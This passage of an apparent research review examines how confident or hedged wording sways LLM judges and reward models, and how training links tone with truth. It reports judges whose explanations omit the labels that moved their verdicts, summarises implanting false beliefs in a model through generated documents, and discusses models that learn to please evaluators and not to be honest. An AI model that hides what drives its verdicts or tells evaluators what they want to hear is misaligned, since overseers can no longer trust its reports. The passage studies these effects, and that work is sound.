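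So confident wording should raise the score of claims the grader believes and lower the score of claims it doubts. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, adopt an ordering of this kind for reward models that are capable of the task:

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I)

Here r is the reward, C is a correct answer, I is an incorrect one, and +U means the answer comes with an expression of uncertainty.

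Many evaluations only test whether an answer matches a reference answer or which of two summaries is more accurate. If the judge has the reference answer or source document in its prompt, tone gives it no further information about accuracy, so its verdict should not depend on tone.

### Cue invariance

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, state this requirement as a causal condition. Let X be the evidence, meaning the source document and the texts under comparison. Let C be a cue that says nothing about their quality, r the verdict and e the judge's written explanation. A judge is cue-invariant if, with X held fixed,

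- P(r | X, do(C = c)) is the same for every c, and
- the average of φ(e), given X and do(C = c), is the same for every c,

where φ is any measurable property of the explanation. (They write the condition with ordinary conditional probabilities, which comes to the same thing when the experimenter sets C.) In a graph, a cue-invariant judge has no arrow from C to either output.

In their main experiments, the cue was a pair of labels on two summaries, saying that a language model wrote one and an older extractive program wrote the other. They compared five conditions:

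| Condition | Intervention | What the judge sees |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | do(C = none) | No labels |
| Truth | do(C = C*) | The correct labels |
| Flip | do(C = C* swapped) | The labels the wrong way round |
| Placebo | do(C = placebo) | Credible badges that carry no information |
| Reveal-After | do(C = C* swapped), then do(C = C*) | Swapped labels, then the correct ones |

Tone is part of the text, so a researcher can't change it and leave X fixed, as they can with labels, which sit outside the summaries. Tapwal and colleagues therefore tested confidence separately, by rewriting one summary to sound more assertive while keeping its factual content. This satisfies the definition only if the rewrite changed nothing except tone, and a single rewrite doesn't cancel side effects as RATE does with a second one.

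### Confident summaries and Proof-Before-Preference

The judges were five open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In most of the experiments, they compared two paraphrases written by the same language model. The two paraphrases were usually close to equal in quality. Of 100 sampled pairs, one human annotator called 94 a tie and another called 92 a tie.

Each judge worked under three procedures. In the first, it gave a direct verdict followed by a short explanation. In the second, it worked through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the third, Proof-Before-Preference, it wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them, without giving a verdict. The notes were then locked, and the judge assigned scores from the notes alone. Those scores determined the ranking.

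The table shows what happened when one summary sounded more confident. Each range covers the five judges.

| Procedure | Rise in verdicts for the confident summary | Share of all movement that went to it | Change in explanation when the verdict stayed the same | Explanations that echoed the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4 to 11 points | 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.13 to 0.18 | 48% to 67% |
| Structured criteria | 8 to 14 points | 0.90 to 0.96 | 0.22 to 0.28 | 50% to 70% |
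| Proof-Before-Preference | 0 to 2 points | 0.00 to 0.15 | 0.08 to 0.11 | 18% to 26% |

The change in explanation is measured as the distance between embeddings, where 0 means identical and 1 means as different as possible. Some change is legitimate, because an explanation that describes a summary should change when the summary's wording does.

Asking the judges to use explicit criteria made them more susceptible to tone. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that criteria such as fluency reward assertive writing, so tone can also affect the verdict through the rubric. But the absolute effect is modest, at 14 points or less, and they report no confidence intervals.

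Both the rise and the share are zero when a cue moves a judge's verdicts only in the direction opposite to the one expected. The rise ignores such movement, and the share counts it only in its denominator. With direct verdicts, Gemma-2-9B chose summary 1 in 54% of comparisons without labels, 100% with the correct labels and 80% with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels should have pushed it towards summary 2, so both measures are zero for the swapped labels, even though the rate moved by 26 points. A cue-invariant judge's verdicts would not move in either direction, so a better measure would count both.

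Proof-Before-Preference makes the notes a mediator, so once they are locked, a cue can affect the scores only through them. But the judge still reads the confident text while writing the notes, so the text's tone can still affect them. The procedure therefore works only to the extent that quoting passages weakens this effect.

The procedure may also be robust simply because judges using it nearly always answer "tie". They gave that answer for 82% to 94% of the unlabelled pairs, and it was correct for these pairs. Repeating the test on pairs where one summary is clearly better, with the confident tone on the worse one, would show whether the procedure resists tone or mostly abstains.

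### Hedged answers and reward models

Fein and colleagues independently varied whether an answer was correct and how confidently it was phrased, which few of the prompt experiments did. They tested five reward models on four sets of questions covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They presented right and wrong answers either plainly ("The answer is...") or after the words "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

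Most of the reward models scored a wrong answer higher without a hedge than with one, which reverses the last step of the ordering. The exception was a Llama-based model from AllenAI, which preferred the hedged version 63% of the time on one of the four sets. When only the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at choosing it over the wrong one fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The fall was 9.4 points for an old DeBERTa model and between 22.6 and 30.6 for the four newer models. On grade-school mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B, which led a standard leaderboard at the time, chose a hedged right answer over an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time.

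The hedge adds seven words, and the same paper found that several of the newer models penalise long answers while DeBERTa rewards them. Length could therefore explain a little of the penalty for hedging, and perhaps part of the difference between DeBERTa and the other models.

They then looked for the penalty inside the models. For each reward model, they averaged the activations at the end of the hedged answers, subtracted the average for the plain answers and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that separates hedged from plain text. To remove it, they replaced each activation h with

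h − (p·h)p

just before the step that turns the activation into a score. The average penalty fell from 22.6 points to about −0.4, so hedged right answers now did as well against wrong ones as plain right answers did. Accuracy on RewardBench2, a general benchmark for reward models, stayed at 70.1%.

Fein and colleagues also split the results by whether the reward model had ranked the unhedged answers correctly. A model that ranked them wrongly treats the right answer as false, so it should score that answer higher when it is hedged. The table shows how often the models scored the right answer higher without a hedge than with one. The percentages are unweighted averages, calculated for this report from the published rates for five models and four sets of questions.

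| | Before removal | After removal | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model had ranked the answers correctly | 92% | 65% | −1.7 |
| The model had ranked them wrongly | 81% | 40% | −1.9 |

After the removal, the models generally preferred plain wording for answers they judged right and hedged wording for answers they judged wrong, as they should under the Brier example. On mathematics, though, Skywork-Qwen-8B still preferred the plain version 61% of the time when it had ranked the answers wrongly.

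In log-odds, the gap between the two rows barely changed, from 0.9 to 1.0. The removal seems to have subtracted a roughly constant penalty for hedging and revealed an existing dependence on the model's own view of the answer. This supports an additive effect of tone, as in three of the five graphs. The weighting graph fits less well because it predicts that confident wording helps most when the model finds a claim implausible, but before the removal such wording helped most when the model found the claim right. These are pooled rates, some of them close to 100%, where log-odds are unstable.

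In a related test, removing the directions for stated confidence helped one reward model and harmed another. Fein and colleagues appended "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to correct answers, noted which label each reward model scored highest, and correlated this with whether the model could pick out the correct answer. A good grader would prefer "high" mainly on questions it gets right. Removing the directions for the three labels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork-Qwen-8B but cut it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork-Llama-8B, whose response to stated confidence evidently contained information about whether the answer was correct. Removing only half of each direction left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation at 0.35.

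*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias in a reward model can redirect optimisation pressure towards other biases, which matters when the reward model is used to train another model.

### Judges that have the right answer

Reward models have to rely on stored knowledge, so a hedge could be a useful clue that an answer is wrong, but a judge with a reference answer doesn't need that clue. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested such judges with EMBER, a benchmark of 2,000 answers to factual questions. GPT-4o added epistemic markers to the answers, and human annotators checked the results. Five judge models then marked each answer as correct or incorrect, with the reference answer in the prompt.

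The table covers the 844 right and 156 wrong answers that GPT-4 had written. The log-odds are a new calculation from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Right answers accepted, plain → hedged | Wrong answers accepted, plain → hedged | Shift for right answers | Shift for wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 53.2% → 12.8% | −3.0 | −2.0 |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 32.1% → 23.8% | −0.5 | −0.4 |
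| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 14.7% → 10.2% | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 8.3% → 11.5% | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 17.9% → 11.4% | −1.5 | −0.5 |

Four of the five judges accepted fewer hedged answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Llama-3-8B's accuracy on wrong answers rose from 47% to 87% when they were hedged, but only because it rejected hedged text in general. If a benchmark placed hedges mostly on wrong answers, hedging would appear to make judges more accurate.

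The size of the effect follows no simple rule. For the three judges with small shifts, scores for right and wrong answers moved by similar amounts, as they would if the effect were additive. GPT-4o's shift was about three times as large for right answers as for wrong ones, though 156 wrong answers are too few to measure a difference in log-odds precisely.

Emphatic markers also lowered acceptance slightly in most judges, so plain wording did best. This conflicts with the preference for assertive summaries that Tapwal and colleagues found. The difference may come from how the confidence was added. An assertive rewrite reads naturally, but some of the marked sentences in EMBER don't, such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds". Some hedges also partly retract the answer, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer", and a strict judge might reject the answer for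 that reason.

Human judges given the same task were right on 87.3% of plain and emphatic answers and 87.0% of hedged ones, so the penalty does not seem inherent in the task.

Asked to choose between a right and a wrong response, GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when neither had markers, 96.2% when only the wrong one had a hedge, and 88.3% when only the right one did. Overall accuracy can also stay nearly the same when many verdicts change. When both responses had hedges, Llama-3-8B's accuracy rose by only 1.9 points, but 22.1% of its verdicts changed, in nearly equal numbers from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

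Adding hedges can reverse a comparison between models. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, it won 22.8%.

### Judges in 2026

Those judges are now old, and larger models in the study were generally less sensitive to markers than smaller ones. However, newer models still react to tone. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) compared two judges from 2024 with five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The newer judges had almost stopped favouring an answer for its position in the prompt, but they reacted at least as strongly to emotional tone (cheerful, sad, angry or fearful).

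The study also covered eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut a typical model's accuracy from 99% to 42%. The drop reflects emotional tone rather than confidence, so it doesn't measure the effect of hedging. Lukassen and colleagues warn that the rewrites may have made the answers less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts were fair.

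Their method still suits the study of confident phrasing. They sent every original prompt twice and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed on repetition from the share that changed with the cue, so that ordinary randomness did not count as bias. They also used the probabilities to find effects that did not change the verdict. For four of the cues, including emotional tone, the typical decision model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on 19% to 24% of prompts without a change in verdict. A study of confident phrasing that counts only changed verdicts would miss such shifts.

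### A confident falsehood against a neutral truth

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, Agarwal and Khanna (2025) tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. One copy of a model explained the correct answer neutrally. Another defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally, with instructions to admit no doubt. A third copy read both arguments in random order, chose one and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

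The persuasion override rate is the share of debates in which the judge picks the false answer. Agarwal and Khanna also weight each debate by the judge's confidence c:

CW-POR = (sum of c over the debates the judge got wrong) / (sum of c over all debates)

The judge's confidence, c, is its own rating divided by 5, multiplied by the probability it gives to its chosen answer. A rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give c = 0.736. Suppose a judge gets three debates out of ten wrong, with c = 0.7 for those three and 0.4 for the other seven. Its plain error rate is 30%, but its error rate weighted by c is 2.1/4.9, or 43%. The weighted rate is higher than the plain one only when the judge is, on average, more confident in its mistakes than in its correct choices.

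For most of the models, the weighted rate was lowest when each side had 90 to 120 words. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that shorter answers lack the detail a judge needs and that longer ones leave more room for rhetoric.

The design can't show how much of this comes from confident phrasing, because tone, argument and truth all change together. The false answer always has a forceful tone and a made-up case to support it, while the true answer has a neutral explanation. The judge's stored knowledge may also favour the false answer, since the questions target popular errors. One question asks which historic club with "Real" in its name and a white and black kit helped found Spain's football league. The correct answer is Real Union, but a judge could pick the false answer, the far more famous Real Madrid, without being persuaded.

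Separating the causes would require debates in which each answer appears in each tone with the same supporting points, plus a baseline in which the judge sees only the two answers. If the judge picked Real Madrid as often in the baseline as in the debate, tone and argument would have had no net effect.

### Explanations that leave out the cue

A judge model's explanation of its verdict can leave out a cue that changed the verdict, so reading explanations is not a reliable substitute for running experiments. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash compare pairs of answers to everyday questions and pairs of short stories, with labels giving a source (such as a human expert or a language model) or a date (1950 or 2025). GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and the other 1950, and 42% of the time when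 the labels were swapped. Neither judge mentioned the labels in any explanation, and both credited qualities such as clarity and completeness instead.

A follow-up with six judges, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Judges still rarely mentioned the labels, but there were exceptions, and these are more damaging to self-report than the silence. All four combinations of influence and acknowledgment occurred:

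| | The judge often named the label | The judge never named it |
|---|---|---|
| The label moved verdicts | Gemma-3-27B, date labels on answers: 37-point shift, named in 46% of explanations | Claude 3 Haiku, date labels on stories: 71-point shift |
| The label barely moved verdicts | Qwen3-235B, ethnicity labels on answers: 3-point shift, named in 46% | GPT-4o, gender labels on answers: 2-point shift |

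Qwen3-235B's explanations were weak evidence of which labels had influenced its verdicts. It named date labels in 57% of its explanations and ethnicity labels in 46%, although date labels shifted its verdicts by 32 points and ethnicity labels had almost no effect. If these rates held generally, a mention would multiply the odds that a label mattered by only 57/46, or 1.24. Claude 3 Haiku named neither kind, so its explanations gave no information about which one mattered.

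This can happen because the explanation is a separate output in the causal graph, with its own possible arrows from the cue and the verdict. An explanation that mentions the cue is evidence of an arrow from cue to explanation, which can exist with or without an arrow from cue to verdict. The prompts in both studies also asked for the chosen response before the reason, so the written reason could not have caused the verdict.

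The influence of tone is even harder to detect in a judge's explanation than that of a label. A judge that names a date label has to refer to a date, but one that favours confident phrasing can call the text "precise" or "clear", which may also be a fair description. Tapwal and colleagues designed their confidence test to catch judges describing certainty as "precision". For direct verdicts, 48% to 67% of explanations echoed the cue, but this count can't show whether a judge was mislabelling certainty or describing the text fairly.

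A judge's explanation is better evidence when the judge writes it before the verdict and a researcher can edit it. In Proof-Before-Preference, for example, a researcher could have the judge score the confident version of a summary using the notes it wrote about the hedged version. If the score fell to the hedged version's level, tone would be affecting the score through the notes.

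## How training links confident wording with truth

If models respond to confident wording, they probably learned to do so during pretraining, training on human feedback, or both. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a huge collection of text. In training on human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common.

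In pretraining, tone and truth go together because both depend on who wrote the text:

truth of the claim ← source → wording

The example of careful and careless sources has this graph, and a model predicts text slightly better by using tone. In that made-up pool, knowing whether a claim is emphatic removes about 0.02 bits of uncertainty about its truth, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Knowing the source removes 0.14 bits. Tone is therefore a weak clue, and weaker still for claims the model has already learned, but it is available in nearly every sentence.

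Human feedback has a different graph:

truth of the claim → rating ← wording

The rating then shapes the model. Wording has its own arrow to the rating, so confident wording can raise the rating even when it carries no information about truth. Suppose half of all answers are true and, independently, half are confident. Raters approve 90% of true confident answers, 70% of true hedged ones, 60% of false confident ones and 30% of false hedged ones. Overall, they approve 75% of confident answers and 50% of hedged ones, so training on these ratings favours confidence. Among the approved answers, the confident ones are true less often (60% against 70%), because confidence doubles the approval rate of false answers but raises that of true answers by less than a third.

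If pretraining is responsible, a model should react to tone before it receives any feedback. De Marez and colleagues found that, after rescaling, tuned and untuned models responded similarly to pressure, which is weak evidence for pretraining. But they measured responses to pressure in general, not to tone specifically, and feedback could still strongly affect reward models and how models phrase their own answers.

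### Personas in the training text

The common-source graph draws on the persona hypothesis, the best-developed account of the pretraining route. In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) suppose that many "agents", such as the BBC or a conspiracy site, produce the training text, each with its own beliefs and style. Truthful agents share features, such as a formal style, and so form a cluster, or persona, that a model can infer from the context.

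Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model's activations reveal a persona before it answers. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activations of Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, as it processed questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. From the question alone, the probe predicted whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 65%, above random guessing. Since Alpaca had not yet answered, they suggest that the activations reflected the question's style or a false assumption in it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

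Next they fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. The share of truthful answers to the other, factually unrelated questions rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers cut it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia didn't raise it. No facts could carry over, so the training may have changed which kind of writer the model imitated. But "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and the model could have just learned to say "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, training on true answers raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, though training on false answers lowered it to 31%.

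A cleaner test used a small model trained from scratch on equations. Each equation began with a token naming an agent, and each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one version of the data, some agents nearly always used the true meanings and others nearly always used the false ones. In the other, every agent was right about some operators and wrong about others, so there was no generally truthful group. The model reliably extended an agent's honesty or dishonesty to an operator it had never seen that agent use, but only when it was trained on the first version.

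Probes could recover both the true and the false answer from this model's activations, whichever agent the equation named. The model seems to compute both answers and then pick the one that matches the agent. This resembles the common-source graph, in which the model's guess about the writer changes its answer but not its estimate of what is true.

The equations have no writing style. A token identifies the agent, whereas a real model would have to infer the agent from the text, and we want to know whether it uses confident wording to do so. Joshi and colleagues also acknowledge that the features that define a persona could be superficial.

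Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that a model may learn to separate true from false statements without stylistic cues, because true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. They trained small models on sequences that state two facts, such as a country's capital and a person's nationality. Both facts are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise random values replace both. A model can compare the first fact with what it has memorised to predict whether the second will be correct. This reduces its prediction error by the uncertainty about whether the sequence is true, which is 1 bit when ρ is 0.5 and 0.72 bits when ρ is 0.8. The models memorised the facts first, and a direction separating true from false sequences appeared in their activations only later.

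After a false first statement, the simplest of these models became less sure of a second, unrelated fact that it had memorised, as the common-source graph predicts. Ravfogel and colleagues report that false statements earlier in a text also bias the later predictions of pretrained models. Their experiments vary the truth of the statements but not their tone, so the results support the arrow from stored knowledge to the guess about the source, which the simple version of the common-source graph left out.

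The evidence that falsehoods cluster in real text is weaker. In a collection of annotated news articles, two events from the same article were both labelled "certain-false" about twice as often as expected by chance. But these labels record whether the article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report on a cancelled summit could contain several "false" events.

### From word counts to answers

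Training text can also shape an answer through sheer repetition, with no role for tone or persona. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, drew a causal graph that runs from facts in the world, through the sentences and word counts in a training set, to a model's completion of a sentence such as "Barack Obama was born in ...". They considered three shortcuts:

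- The model repeats a sentence it has memorised.
- It picks the place that most often follows "was born in", whoever the subject is.
- It picks the place that most often appears near "Barack Obama", whatever the sentence says about him.

Retraining models on altered text would have been too expensive, so they estimated the effects from existing data with the backdoor adjustment:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z = z) P(Z = z), summed over every value z

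The formula takes the effect of X for each value of the confounders Z, then averages these effects, weighted by how common each value is. For the careful and careless sources it gives 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60%, the same 77.5% as before. Elazar and colleagues found significant effects for the shortcuts in the 32 models they studied, all older than today's chat assistants.

So part of K may reflect co-occurrence in the training text. A myth that people repeat often can have a high K even if nobody states it emphatically. Elazar and colleagues' graph has no node for a text's source or tone. Adding tone alone would be a mistake because the adjustment would attribute the source's effects to tone, and researchers rarely know how reliable each sentence's source was.

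Some evidence suggests that models learn how to express confidence separately from the subject matter. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traces the confidence models state in their answers to influential training examples. Examples that shared no words with the question but mentioned "confidence" influenced some models, especially OLMo2-13B.

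### Learning which text to trust

Wording in the training text might also affect how firmly a model stores a claim. None of the five graphs covers this, because they all start from a fixed K.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested the idea with artificial markers. They gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on definitions of these aliases ("xyz is Cleopatra") and on questions and answers about them. Each definition began with one of two markers, both random strings. Definitions with the first marker agreed with the answers, and definitions with the second contradicted them.

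In a second stage, Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained the model on new definitions without any questions. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better when the definition carried the reliable tag. The gap was small but held up over 20 runs, and it was larger in larger models. It might reflect distrust of the unreliable tag more than trust in the reliable one. When asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better on definitions with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag, and the researchers could not explain why.

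In the standard format, a probe trained on the model's activations during a question could not identify which tag had accompanied the definition. The model is therefore unlikely to look up the tag when it answers. The tag probably had its effect earlier, while the model was storing the definition.

Later work with more natural text found a much smaller effect. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false beliefs in Llama 3.3 70B by training it on 40,000 generated documents that treated a falsehood as fact, for example that cakes bake at 450°F. Rewriting the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none made no difference to how well the belief took hold. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the belief on some tests, but this rewrite changed more than the apparent authority of the text.

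Success depended more on how plausible the model had found the falsehood beforehand and on whether the documents stated it clearly and directly. Prior plausibility, a measure close to K, explained roughly 60% of the variation in success across 24 falsehoods. Rewriting vague documents to be more direct strengthened the belief considerably. This comes close to testing confident wording, but a direct document also gives the model more of the claim to learn from.

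The two results may be compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had just taught their model that the tags predicted the answers, while Slocum and colleagues relied on whatever link between credentials and truth the model had learned in pretraining. The documents Slocum and colleagues used also all agreed with one another, so repetition may have outweighed the source. Recent experiments summarised in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) are consistent with this explanation. In one, models preferred claims from institutions to claims from individuals until the less credible claim appeared several times. In another, models could barely tell reliable sources from unreliable ones and relied about twice as much on a source's popularity as on its reliability.

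### How raters respond to assertive answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied the causal effect of wording on ratings in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had language models write 1,500 product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides under hidden instructions. One instruction asked for an authoritative and persuasive answer, another asked for a cautious and uncertain one, and two more varied the complexity of the language. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality, another marked errors, and a third rated assertiveness and complexity. Hosking and colleagues then checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

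The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, more of them in assertive text and fewer in cautious text. In a separate analysis of 900 outputs, factual errors had little weight in the overall quality scores, while refusing to answer lowered the score far more. So even when raters noticed a factual error, it lowered the score only slightly.

The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main results, though they say including them doesn't change the conclusions much. Still, if models refused the harder requests, the remaining cautious answers were responses to easier ones. Those answers also tended to be shorter and to contain fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in them than in ordinary answers, even though the crowdworkers thought they had more.

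Quality and assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 across the outputs. Hosking and colleagues say the direction of causation is unclear, since raters may reward assertiveness or may perceive good answers as more assertive. They also found that Llama 2 13B, which was trained extensively on human preferences, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of quality. They call this comparison preliminary, and it covers only a few models that differed in many ways.

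A later experiment avoided the refusals by editing finished text. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people one example of a model's moral judgment of a situation, with its reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted flaw (a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail). The researchers randomly assigned a hedged, neutral or confident tone, independently of the flaw, by swapping words such as "might" and "definitely".

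| Tone | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Because tone was assigned at random, tone caused the difference in the first column. But the difference may not come entirely from missed errors. The three rates average 46%, which is close to the average for all the reasoning, sound and flawed (48%), and well below the average for the flawed reasoning alone (58%). The rates therefore seem to include the sound examples, where a confident tone may have prevented false alarms. Still, Park and colleagues found the largest effect on missing steps, the hardest flaw to spot.

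Agreement and trust barely moved, but tone could still affect ratings by making people miss errors, because that effect would be too small to detect here. People who missed a flaw rated their agreement 0.78 points higher than people who caught it. Reported errors fell by 10 percentage points, which would raise average agreement by only about 0.08 points, less than the margins of error of around 0.2. The study also concerns moral judgments of pictures and text, so it doesn't show how large the effect is for facts.

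### Training against a reward model

Even a small bias in ratings can have a large effect once a reward model has learned it. Training usually maximises reward while keeping the language model close to its starting point. In theory, the optimum multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(R/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Here R is the reward, and a smaller β lets the model move further. Suppose a model words an answer confidently half the time, the confident version gets 0.2 more reward, and β is 0.1. The odds of confident wording rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, so the model uses it 88% of the time.

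One remedy is to train the reward model to ignore tone. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar method, CROME. Its causal graph separates an answer's causal attributes, such as factuality and relevance, which determine its true quality, from spurious ones, such as length and formatting, which only correlate with quality in the training data. A language model lists the causal attributes and rewrites answers to make one of them better or worse, and the reward model learns to prefer the better version.

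These rewrites can also alter spurious features. A more factual version may also sound more confident, and the reward model could learn to reward the tone. CROME therefore attaches the same pairs of answers to an unrelated question and labels them a tie. Neither answer addresses that question, so the reward model learns to ignore their remaining differences. The method raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, by up to 5.4%, but that figure doesn't show whether sensitivity to confident wording fell.

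Confident wording fits poorly as either a causal or a spurious attribute. Srivastava and colleagues assume that true quality doesn't depend on spurious attributes once the causal ones are fixed. But under the Brier score, the value of confident wording depends on factuality. A reward model that ignored tone would not penalise a wrong answer more for being stated confidently.

Correcting one bias can make another worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a reward model with and without a penalty for long answers, with four runs at each of three penalty strengths. The table compares no penalty with the strongest penalty.

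| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the length penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed the same as before training, so the penalty caused the shift. Training with the penalty probably removed hedges because they add words and reward models already tend to score them lower. Accuracy may also have dropped because shorter answers leave less room to work through a problem.

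The paper also proves that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers can't reveal this kind of failure, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The proof constructs four cases that have identical test results and differ only in the language model that training starts from. The correction succeeds in one case, but in others it shifts the bias elsewhere or does harm. The remedy is to train a model or select answers with the corrected reward, then measure the resulting answers, including features that nobody meant to change. None of the 30 published corrections in the paper's survey was tested for its effect on confidence this way. Fein and colleagues fixed reward models' rankings of existing answers by removing the hedging direction inside those models, but a model trained against the corrected reward might still end up overconfident.

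Rewarding answers that people judge to be true may not make a model honest. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest model, even when the feedback is always correct during training. A model could instead learn to give whatever answers its evaluators would judge true. While the evaluators are right, this model and an honest one give the same answers and so receive the same feedback. Their answers diverge later, on questions where the evaluators would be wrong.

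The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show which kind of model training usually produces, and it doesn't cover tone. It also assumes perfect feedback. If raters miss errors in assertive text, a model that learned to be convincing would score higher than an honest one. The theorem doesn't apply to training methods that also use a model's internal activations.

### If confidence stopped tracking truth

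Both routes predict that tone influences a model because of what tone predicted in training. If confident and hedged claims in the training text were equally likely to be true, the pretraining route would give a model no reason to treat "definitely" as a clue, and the coefficient on phrasing should shrink. To remove the influence on the feedback route, tone must also stop predicting the rating. In the invented example of the raters, training favoured a confident tone even though it had no connection with truth. Ratings from people who check every claim, or from an answer key, would break the link between tone and rating.

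In the closest test, Krasheninnikov and colleagues attached random tags to definitions and varied α, the share of definitions with the reliable tag that were consistent with the answers and also the share with the unreliable tag that were inconsistent. As α rose, so did the difference in how much the model absorbed definitions with each tag. At 0.5, where the tags predicted nothing, they had no effect. At 0.95, the tag had more effect than the evidence, and the model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag.

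Nobody appears to have published the same experiment with confident wording, though it would be simple to run. Researchers could invent a few thousand people and places and write claims about them, making confident claims true with probability α and hedged ones true with probability 1 − α. They could then fine-tune copies of one model on sets with different values of α. The rational shift in log-odds between hedged and confident wording is 2 ln(α/(1 − α)), which is 0 when α is 0.5, about 1.5 when it is 0.68, and 5.9 when it is 0.95. Comparing each model's measured shift with these values would show whether it had learned how much weight to give tone or only the right direction.

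The result would probably be messier than it was for the tags. The tags were random strings with no meaning before the experiment, but a pretrained model has already processed "definitely" many times, and a little fine-tuning may not undo what it learned. Hedging should also still have some effect at α = 0.5, because "might be" makes a weaker claim than "is" however reliable the speaker. To test the feedback route, researchers could randomise the tone of a set of answers, have ordinary raters score them, score them again from an answer key, and train a separate reward model on each set of scores.

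## Whether confident wording changes the model's internal estimate of truth

The phrasing-as-evidence and separate-effects graphs predict the same answers about a claim, so researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether confident wording raises its internal estimate of truth, E, or only changes the answer. The usual candidate for E is a truth direction, a direction in the model's activations (the numbers each layer passes to the next) along which true and false statements separate.

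Nobody appears to have published the most direct experiment, which would measure the model's activation along the truth direction after hedged and emphatic versions of the same claim. The closest results show that a claim in the prompt can shift this measurement, but irrelevant text can too. They also show that a model can change what it says while the measurement changes little.

### How researchers find a truth direction

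Marks and Tegmark (2023) used a simple method, which Schouten and colleagues describe and reuse. Researchers run a model on many true and false statements and record the activations for each one. They then subtract one average from the other:

θ = average for true statements − average for false statements

The result, θ, is the truth direction. A probe scores a new statement with activations x by computing

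reading = 1 / (1 + exp(−θ·x))

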